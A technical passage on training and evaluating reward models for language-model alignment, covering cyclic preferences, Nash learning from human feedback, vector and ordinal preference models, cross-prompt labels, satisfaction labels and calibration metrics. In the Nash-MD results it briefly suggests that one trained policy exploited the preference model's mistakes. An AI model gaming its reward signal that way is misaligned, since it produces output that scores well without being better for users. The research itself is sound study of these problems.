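They tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models' input did not indicate which criterion applied to a pair. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response.

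| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging by the 1st percentile roughly halved the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by two points. Judging by the average of the same score ranges did worse than the standard model, so the benefit came from using the low end of each range rather than from better scores overall. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy with those models.

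Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimate the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from hidden context. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures differ too much for any one to count as a measurement. If the calculation pools responses to different prompts, arbitrary prompt offsets would also raise the share.

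### Prompts that leave the criterion unstated

Sometimes the missing information concerns the user rather than the rater. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and a rater who sees only the question has to guess. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) think this helps explain why annotators often agree on only about 65% of pairs. They suggest first specifying or inferring the context, then judging the responses for that context.

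Let Δ be the true reward gap and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If c is the context the user had in mind and ĉ the one the model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the context. The second is how far a wrong guess about the context shifts its estimate. If the model favours a technical answer by 2.0 for doctors and a plain one by 1.0 for patients, mistaking a doctor for a patient shifts the estimated gap by 3.0. When a model judges well in a known context, most of the remaining work is inferring the context, so Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators could spend their time describing it. At the extreme, if the context could be "the preferred response is B", judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer.

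To test whether models use context when judging preferences, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, for example, one criterion calls for nutritional facts and history, and the other for the effect on the food industry. Existing models used the added context, but not consistently. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B across the data sets tested. A single context, such as a user profile, could also serve for many comparisons, and as few as 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer it well. The examples are synthetic and were designed to be fairly easy to judge once the context is known, so these results may overstate how well the method works for real users.

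Stating the context would remove the cycle, since each of the three raters has a ranking that scores can fit. It would not fully solve the Pell Grant problem, because if both groups of students were unanimous, their votes would look equally strong even though one group has twenty times as much at stake.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the score altogether. They train a pairwise reward model and then look for a policy that does well against every other policy. Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that raters prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The goal is the policy π that achieves

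max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. Because the game treats both players alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. For the cycle, that policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that always wrote A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote C.

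Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium policy respects diverse preferences better than a policy that maximises reward. In their example, one group of raters firmly prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of raters, A has a slightly higher reward than B or C, so a policy that only maximised reward would always write A. At 34%, 33% and 33%, it would always write B, whereas the equilibrium policy would barely change.

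The KL penalty weakens this argument because it limits how far a small difference in reward can shift the policy. In the first case, the reward gap between A and B is only about 0.027. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, which Munos and colleagues used in their RLHF experiments, a policy that starts out writing each response equally often would end up writing A about 43% of the time and B about 25%, rather than always writing A.

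Munos and colleagues search for the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that its response wins, minus one half, minus a KL penalty. The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy, because a policy trained only against itself may cycle around the equilibrium without converging. A simplified version of Nash-MD provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty.

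"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with 92,820 human comparisons for training. The pairwise preference model predicted human choices with about 78% accuracy, against 76% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judged the trained policies. The best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Other blends won between 28% and 56%, and pure self-play won 49%. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

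Munos and colleagues say the experiment is not meant to show that one method is superior. The two methods used preference models of different accuracy and different KL coefficients, and the 59.8% comes from the best of several settings. The experiment also does not show whether cycles affected the result.

Nash learning also does not solve the Pell Grant problem. If there are only two responses and 80% of votes are against mentioning the grant, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to never mention it.

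### A vector for each response

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the idea of evaluating each response separately but give it a list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest version of their general preference model, response 1 gets the pair (a₁, b₁), response 2 gets (a₂, b₂), and the log odds of preferring response 1 are

s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

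Swapping the responses reverses the sign. If every response has b = 1, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Letting b vary makes cycles possible. The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of equal length at angles of 0°, 120° and 240° therefore form a cycle, in which each response beats the next and the last beats the first. With a squared length of 0.80, the log odds for each win are 0.80 × sin 120° = 0.69, and the model reproduces the three raters' two-thirds majorities.

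Longer vectors add several such terms together. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among n responses. But the required length grows with n, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that, for any fixed length, the model cannot represent some patterns in which one response beats every response in a cycle. The main practical advantage is that the model needs less computation. To compare 16 responses, the network processes each of them once, whereas a pairwise reward model would have to process 120 pairs.

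On four artificial data sets built to contain cycles, the general preference model predicted every preference correctly. Bradley-Terry models scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so three of these scores are close to the 67% maximum, although Zhang and colleagues compare the results to random guessing.

The results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, are less clear. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the vector model averaged 82.3% at its best length and the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the averages were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%, and the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead on reasoning. In each test item, the model picks the better of two responses. A single pair cannot contain a cycle, so the gains must have another cause, such as easier training.

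Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge their answers against its own. The vector model's policies had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but they wrote longer answers, which LLM judges tend to favour. When win rates were corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry policies led in 10 of the 12. In the final round of one 8-billion-parameter run, the vector model's policy averaged 3,249 tokens per answer and had a corrected win rate of 39.0%, while the Bradley-Terry policy averaged 1,969 tokens and had a corrected win rate of 40.4%.

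### How common cycles are

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers to questions, also tests how often LLM judges contradict themselves. GPT-4o's pairwise choices among three answers formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These figures exclude sets of three in which one answer won both of its first two comparisons, because the third comparison could not then complete a cycle.

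Noise alone can produce cycles in single judgements, so these cycles do not show that scores are inadequate. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and raters choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If one rater judges each pair once, the choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time. Only a cycle in the choice rates, measured over many judgements of each pair, would rule out a single score. Measuring these rates for people would require many raters to judge all three pairs for the same prompt.

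Even strong disagreement between raters rarely produces a majority cycle among any particular three responses. If three raters each ranked the three responses at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. But 16 responses contain 560 sets of three, so a cycle is much more likely somewhere among all 16 than among the best few.

Mild departures from the Bradley-Terry model also do limited damage. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a form of Nash learning that uses log odds instead of win probabilities. When Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences exactly, its solution is the same as RLHF's. When they nearly fit, the first step of a natural training procedure almost matches RLHF where each response's reward is its average log odds against the starting policy. The second step adds the main correction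 for what the scores miss, and later steps change little. A developer who suspects mildly cyclic preferences could therefore get most of the method's benefit from two rounds of training against a pairwise reward model.

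## Choosing the labels and the training objective

A developer who keeps a single score per response must decide what to ask raters and how to turn their answers into a loss. The usual label, a choice between two responses to the same prompt, leaves the prompt offset free and measures gaps in units of rater agreement. Other labels settle more, but only as far as people apply the same standard to every prompt:

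| Label | Does it settle the offset? | Does it settle the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between responses to one prompt | No | Only in units of rater agreement |
| Choice between responses to different prompts | Yes, if raters can compare them | Only if raters are equally noisy on all pairs |
| Graded preference or tie within one prompt | No | Yes, if each grade means the same on every prompt |
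| Rating of a single response | Yes, if raters share a standard | Yes, on the same condition |
| User's reaction to a single response | Yes, if users react alike | Yes, on the same condition |

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula requires the two responses to share a prompt. Suppose a rater prefers a correct answer about eggs to a birthday message with the wrong name. The loss is −log σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)), and adding a constant to every score for the egg prompt changes that loss. In the toy reward model with a weight u on cooking prompts, u no longer cancels, so training can fit it. If such comparisons link all the prompts, the only constant that can be added without changing the loss is one added to every score in the data set.

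Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they expect raters to make fewer mistakes. In their model, a rater picks the better response with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in quality and β is the rater's skill (not the KL coefficient). A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right. If quality follows a normal distribution, the share of correct labels depends only on β²σ², where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two responses:

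| β²σ² | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Sun and colleagues define σ² as the variance of each response's quality, but their figures fit the variance of the difference in quality between two responses, which is twice as large.

Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good. Responses to different prompts also differ because the model handles some prompts better than others. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, pairing responses across prompts doubles the variance of the difference in quality. If β²σ² = 1 for same-prompt pairs, the share of correct labels then rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that random cross-prompt pairing never lowers the expected share of correct labels under two conditions. Quality must have the same symmetric,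 single-peaked distribution for every prompt, apart from its centre and spread, and a rater's accuracy must rise with Δ at a diminishing rate.

The proof also assumes that raters are as skilled at comparing responses to different prompts as responses to the same prompt. In the example above, the gain disappears if β is 29% lower for cross-prompt comparisons, because that halves β².

Making comparisons easier can also make them less informative. If the score has a single learned weight, the information that one comparison gives about the weight is proportional to g²p(1 − p), where g is the reward gap and p = σ(g). This peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where raters choose the better response 92% of the time. Widening the gaps helps when raters are right only two-thirds of the time, but widening them past 2.4 makes each label less informative.

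Sun and colleagues tested the idea on responses from six models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. They trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs, in which the two responses came either from the same prompt or from random prompts, and used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Cross-prompt training led to better picks on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data sets.

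Cross-prompt training helped more when the responses to a prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt and built training pairs from either the two in the middle or the best and the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often produced reward models that barely improved on the base model. Cross-prompt training helped a great deal with those pairs but made little difference with the best and worst. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had quality differences about as small as those in the middle pairs, so same-prompt training may well have this problem on ordinary data sets.

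The rater and the test used in the experiments both limit what a developer can conclude from them. A reward model served as the rater, with errors simulated at β = 1. It scored every response, so comparing an egg answer with a birthday message was no harder than comparing two egg answers. If that reward model had itself learned from same-prompt choices, the overall level of its scores for each prompt was arbitrary, and the new models learned to copy those levels. The test would not reveal this, because best-of-500 compares responses only within a prompt. The gains are therefore evidence of better ranking within prompts, but the experiments did not test whether scores are comparable across prompts.

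It is also unknown whether people can reliably compare answers to different prompts. The question "Which answer is better?" is fairly clear when both answers are about boiling eggs. But when a rater compares a perfect answer about eggs with a flawed but useful proof of a hard theorem, the choice depends on whether the rater considers the user's benefit, the difficulty of the task or the distance from an ideal answer. Each criterion implies different reward levels for the prompts.

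One compromise is to compare responses to similar prompts, such as two cooking questions, an approach Sun and colleagues note in earlier work. Chains of similar prompts could still link much of a data set. Before paying for a large number of labels, a developer could have several raters judge each of a few hundred cross-prompt pairs and check whether they agree about as often as they do on same-prompt pairs.

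### Predicting wins one response at a time

Sun and colleagues also propose a loss that does not use the difference between scores. Each comparison supplies two separate examples, the chosen response with the label "win" and the rejected one with the label "loss". A classifier learns to predict the label from one prompt and response:

loss = −log σ(s(chosen)) − log(1 − σ(s(rejected)))

The reward is s, the log odds of winning. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the same work, treats this reward as sufficient because picking the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly. A developer can therefore use any ordinary classifier, including one built from decision trees.

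Adding a constant to a prompt's scores does change this loss, but the level the scores reach in training depends on which responses are compared. With same-prompt pairs, every comparison gives the prompt one win and one loss, so a flexible classifier centres each prompt's scores near zero, whether its responses are excellent or terrible, which is much the same convention as the centring penalty. With cross-prompt pairs, s reflects how often a response beats responses to prompts in general, so its level carries information about quality.

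The same dependence appears in a bound that Sun and colleagues derive. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, then

s ≥ r − log E[exp(r of the opponent)]

They treat the last term as a constant. That is correct when opponents come from all prompts, but when opponents come from the same prompt, the term is larger for prompts where the competition is stronger.

In the best-of-500 tests, the classifiers generally beat the Bradley-Terry models at every training size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers implies that about 16% would disagree with the majority on each pair, which would favour the classifiers if the minority is usually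 mistaken. However, all these reward models were small and took a fixed numerical summary of the text as input, and the ranking could differ when developers fine-tune a whole language model.

### Rating each response

A rater can also score each response separately, say from 0 to 4. The developer then trains the reward model by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating. This determines the offset, because if the scores for a prompt's n responses have the same mean as their ratings, adding c to every score raises the total loss by nc². The ratings also determine the scale, because they show how far apart two scores should be.

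*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that small errors in individual scores guarantee small errors in predicted preferences. The converse does not hold, because adding the same offset to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

Training on ratings exposes the model to differences in leniency between raters. These differences cancel in comparisons, because a lenient rater is lenient to both responses. Suppose leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of half a point, and three raters rate both responses to a prompt. Their average leniency has a standard deviation of 0.29 points and shifts both responses' average ratings equally, so it acts as a random offset for that prompt. Regression averages out these offsets only if many similar prompts go to different raters.

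Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared regression and Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these labels and tested it on RewardBench:

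| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2% |

The best version of each method alone scored almost the same on RewardBench, 93.0% and 92.7%. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because sampling error is about half a point and Wang and colleagues chose their learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score. RewardBench also never compares scores across prompts, so it doesn't measure the benefit of regression fixing each prompt's offset.

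The combined method did best, probably because the two kinds of label contain different information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. When Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9%, no better than regression alone.

The second stage may have removed the model's absolute scale, though. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, but the best final model's scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7. That model had also gone through a step that exaggerated the changes from Bradley-Terry training, which raised its accuracy to 94.1%. To combine the second stage's accuracy with the first stage's levels, a developer would need to keep the regression loss during both stages or add another training signal for levels, such as the prompt means that the Poolwise method uses.

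Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data with a fixed cutoff, and Bradley-Terry models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt. They call the regression scores well calibrated because they stay near the 0-to-4 range and each number has a stated meaning, but neither property guarantees that scores are comparable across prompts.

The evidence against the Bradley-Terry scores is also weaker than it looks. It is that a response scoring −15 is equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. But RewardBench labels a response "chosen" because it is better than the other response to the same prompt. Even a perfect absolute score would have some value at which chosen and rejected responses are equally common, because the worse response to one prompt can be as good as the better response to another.

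A reward model can still train a policy well when the absolute level of its scores has no meaning. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with their best reward model and the REINFORCE algorithm. Their setup compared each response's reward with those of three other responses to the same prompt, so any offset shared by all four rewards cancelled out. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM to judge responses to difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0.

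The annotators' agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was initially 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Much of that rise is automatic, since they removed the labels that disagreed, but the filtering also improved the reward model. Keeping the disputed 10% of pairs lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every judgement as well lowered it to 92.3%.

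### Graded preferences and ties

Wang and colleagues also removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, out of concern that they might add noise. But these pairs contain information about scale, because they indicate that the reward gap should be small.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a loss that can use them. It treats a rater's grade as an estimate z of the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Better" counts as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5. With g as the reward gap,

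loss = −z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(g))

When z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When z is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10, and for a tie (z = 0.5) it is lowest at a gap of zero. The rater's grade sets the target gap, so the target can differ between pairs, unlike in label smoothing.

Graded labels also reduce noise. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap g is σ(g) − z, so the average slope at a given gap depends only on the average of z. If 75% of people prefer the first response, yes-or-no labels average 0.75, but each one is either 1 or 0, and their standard deviation is 0.43. If every rater instead marks the first response "slightly better", each label is exactly 0.75, and a single label gives the information that would otherwise take many votes.

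This relies on the "wisdom of the crowd", the paper's term for the assumption that people's grades average out to the true share. In its experiments, five-level labels produced more accurate reward models than three-level labels, which in turn beat binary ones, on both familiar and new kinds of data. Including some tied pairs also helped. But a reward model generated the labels, so the assumption held by design.

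Human raters may use "slightly better" to describe the size of a difference, whereas z describes how many people would agree. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to grade by size, with "slightly better" reserved for minor differences and matters of taste, and "much better" for cases where one answer is correct and the other is not. Nearly everyone might prefer the tidier of two equally correct tables, in which case z should be close to 1 even though the improvement is slight.

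A developer has to choose what the preference grades mean. Grades defined as the share of people who would agree with a preference support probability calibration. The developer can instead define grades by how much better one response is than the other. This can bring the reward gap closer to the difference in quality, which choices alone cannot separate from rater noise, but the predicted probabilities will then no longer match how often people choose each response.

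The weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* makes the reward gap reflect the strength of raters' preferences as well as how the votes split. It multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If 75% of raters call the first response much better and 25% call the second slightly better, the weighted votes are 2.25 to 0.25. The best-fitting model then predicts a 90% preference for the first response and a gap of 2.20, twice the gap that the raw votes imply. Another version uses the loss −log σ(g − m), which pushes the gap g above m. If the gap is 1 and the raters said "much better", this loss is high, at 2.13, even though the order is right.

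The evidence that using preference strength helps is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, weighting raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, but adding a margin did not improve it when they trained from scratch. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on smaller models and a different data set. Weighting changed RewardBench accuracy from 72.3% to 72.5% on one model and from 75.2% to 74.8% on the other, and the margin lowered it on both. They suspect that this was partly due to noise in the strength labels.

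None of these losses determines the offset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes further by giving each response a probability distribution over quality levels, with the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

### Satisfaction in real conversations

Users also judge single responses without being asked, by thanking a chatbot or telling it that it made a mistake. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each follow-up message and inferred how satisfied the user was. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no view, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

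The final data set has 186,000 responses at four levels: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and clear satisfaction (4). The levels have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression. For each response, the model estimates three probabilities: that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the errors in these three yes-or-no predictions. The score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected level. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

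Each label rates a single response on a common scale, so adding an offset to all of one prompt's scores changes the loss. Peng and colleagues directly tested whether scores were comparable across prompts, using 948 held-out responses that had drawn either positive or negative reactions. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, usually from a different conversation. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. WildReward did clearly better than the conventional reward models they tested.

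The comparison favours WildReward, however, because a simplified version of the pipeline that labelled its training data also labelled the test data, and both sets used conversations from WildChat. The other models had never trained on such labels. Two authors checked the negative cases by hand and discarded those that seemed to reflect personal taste rather than a poor response.

A high AUC can also come from the prompts alone. Suppose half the test cases are coding questions, where 70% of reactions are negative, and half are recipes, where 30% are. Scoring every recipe answer above every coding answer would give an AUC of 0.70 without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Comparing WildReward with a model that sees only the prompt would show how much of its advantage comes from judging responses.

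Satisfaction also differs from quality in ways that matter for safety, since users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and correct their labels, which changed only 572 of them. Without that step, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tests where refusal was the right response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Some labels may also reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgement rather than the user's, because its instructions allowed it to assess the response itself when the user's message was unclear.

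The model ranks responses to the same prompt respectably for one trained without preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the conventional models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. With the same amount of data, models trained on reactions from ten times as many users did better.

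Peng and colleagues also report good probability calibration. They used half of a benchmark to fit a curve that converts score gaps to probabilities, then tested it on the other half. WildReward's predicted confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, another reward model. This difference doesn't show that one kind of label gives better calibration than another, since Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM among the models trained by regression on ratings.

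### Weak updates from similar responses

The training objective can distort the scale even when the labels are good. Xie and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model learns less from a pair when it represents the two responses similarly. If r = w · h, where h is the network's representation of a response, the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which determines how training changes w, has length

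(1 − σ(g)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the distance between the two representations. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network, assuming that the network changes smoothly.

Suppose two proofs differ in one wrong step and are a distance of 1 apart, and the model scores the worse proof higher by 1.0. The error factor is 0.73, so the update has size 0.73. Now suppose a refusal and a harmful answer are a distance of 10 apart, and the model already ranks them correctly by 2.0. The error factor is only 0.12, but the update has size 1.2, so this pair changes the weights more than the pair the model gets wrong.

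Xie and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates grew with distance. Reasoning pairs in RewardBench, which often differ by a single mistake, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

The distance between h₁ and h₂ also limits the fitted gap directly, because the gap, w · (h₁ − h₂), cannot exceed the length of w times that distance. A model that represents a correct proof and a flawed one almost identically will give them similar scores, even if every expert would choose the correct one. Prompts with near-identical responses can therefore have gaps that are too small, for reasons unrelated to rater agreement.

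The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent training divided by that pair's own distance. This gives close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. The weighting changes how strongly training pulls a pair towards its best-fitting gap, but not the size of that gap. NormBT also does not constrain the offset.

Xie and colleagues tested it on two small language models and two data sets:

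| Language model | Training data | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, standard | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The gains came mostly in reasoning, as the explanation predicts, and among pairs with small distances. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories, such as ordinary chat, where Llama trained on the Skywork data dropped from 86.0% to 83.8%. In a best-of-n test with up to 402 responses per prompt, a larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses that NormBT picked. Without the running average, Gemma's overall accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8%, below standard training. Penalising scores that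 did not sum to zero across a batch, which is similar to the centring penalty, left overall accuracy unchanged at 72.2%.

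## Testing whether scores are calibrated

Probability calibration is easier to test than cross-prompt comparability because it requires only held-out comparisons of the kind that developers already collect for training. Testing cross-prompt comparability requires labels that put responses to different prompts on one scale, and most reward model benchmarks have none.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

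To measure probability calibration, a developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability, for example ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the average prediction should match the share of pairs in which people chose the response that the model favoured. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the mismatches, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | f_b − p_b |

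Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, n is the total number of pairs, p_b is the average prediction in the bin, and f_b is the share of its pairs that the model predicted correctly.

Suppose a reward model predicts that people will choose its favoured response with probability 0.9 in each of 100 pairs and 0.6 in each of another 100. People choose the favoured response in 75 of the first 100 pairs and 60 of the second. The errors are 0.15 and 0, and the two groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.075.

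Shrinking every reward gap by the same factor can reduce the ECE but cannot bring it to zero, because the first 100 pairs need a factor of one half and the others need no change. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and halving that gap lowers the prediction to 0.75, which matches what people did. Halving every gap also lowers the predictions of 0.6 to 0.55, which is too low, and the ECE falls to 0.025.

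The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if people chose the response and 0 if they did not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore costs 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures:

| Predictions | First 100 pairs (75% as predicted) | Other 100 pairs (60% as predicted) | ECE | Brier score |
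|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| All gaps halved | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.215 |
| Each group corrected separately | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last row shows why it helps to report the Brier score as well as calibration. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of each pair is random, because the first response then wins half the time. But the model is useless because it can't tell the responses apart, and the Brier score penalises it for this.

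The order of the responses matters when computing ECE. Preference data sets usually list the chosen response first. If a developer measures the predicted probability that the first response wins, the outcome is always 1, and every prediction below 1 adds to the error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by including each pair in both orders with opposite labels. Grouping pairs by the response the model favours, as in the example, also avoids the problem.

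Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance differences in either direction count as errors. With 100 pairs in each of the two bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.03 on average. A test of that size could not detect the table's improvement from 0.025 to zero.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can hide errors, too. Suppose a model predicts 0.85 for 100 coding pairs and 100 essay pairs, and 95 of the coding pairs but only 75 of the essay pairs go as predicted. The total is 170 of 200, or 85%, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the model is off by 10 points on both kinds of prompt. A correction that uses only the reward gap can't fix both errors, because the gaps are identical. The developer has to measure ECE separately for each kind of prompt and, if the errors differ, fit a separate scale for each.

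### Reward models on RewardBench 2

To measure ECE on RewardBench 2, *Calibrated Preference Learning* turned each Bradley-Terry model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett-Luce extension of the formula:

P(response i is best) = exp(r_i) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄) )

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, which is correct only if "score" means the positive strength s. Applying that version to ordinary reward scores, which can be negative, could give negative probabilities.

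The test pooled the predictions for all four positions into ten bins. It left out two models trained with a different kind of loss and the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but some models did well on one measure and less well on the other. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a model that gives nearly every correct answer a probability close to 1 will have both high accuracy and a low ECE.

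The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a response addresses the question. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* suggests that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, while one slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, so a model's confidence is less reliable for mathematics.

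These ECE values can't be compared directly with values for pairs. If a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.9, splits the rest equally, and is right 75% of the time, its error is 0.15 on the favourite and 0.05 on each of the other three responses. The four-way ECE averages these errors, giving 0.075, while the same overconfidence on pairs would give 0.15. The benchmark also uses correct answers in place of votes. If 73% of raters prefer the correct answer, a model that predicts 73% is calibrated to the raters but underconfident on the benchmark, where the correct answer always wins.

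### Why most benchmarks miss an offset

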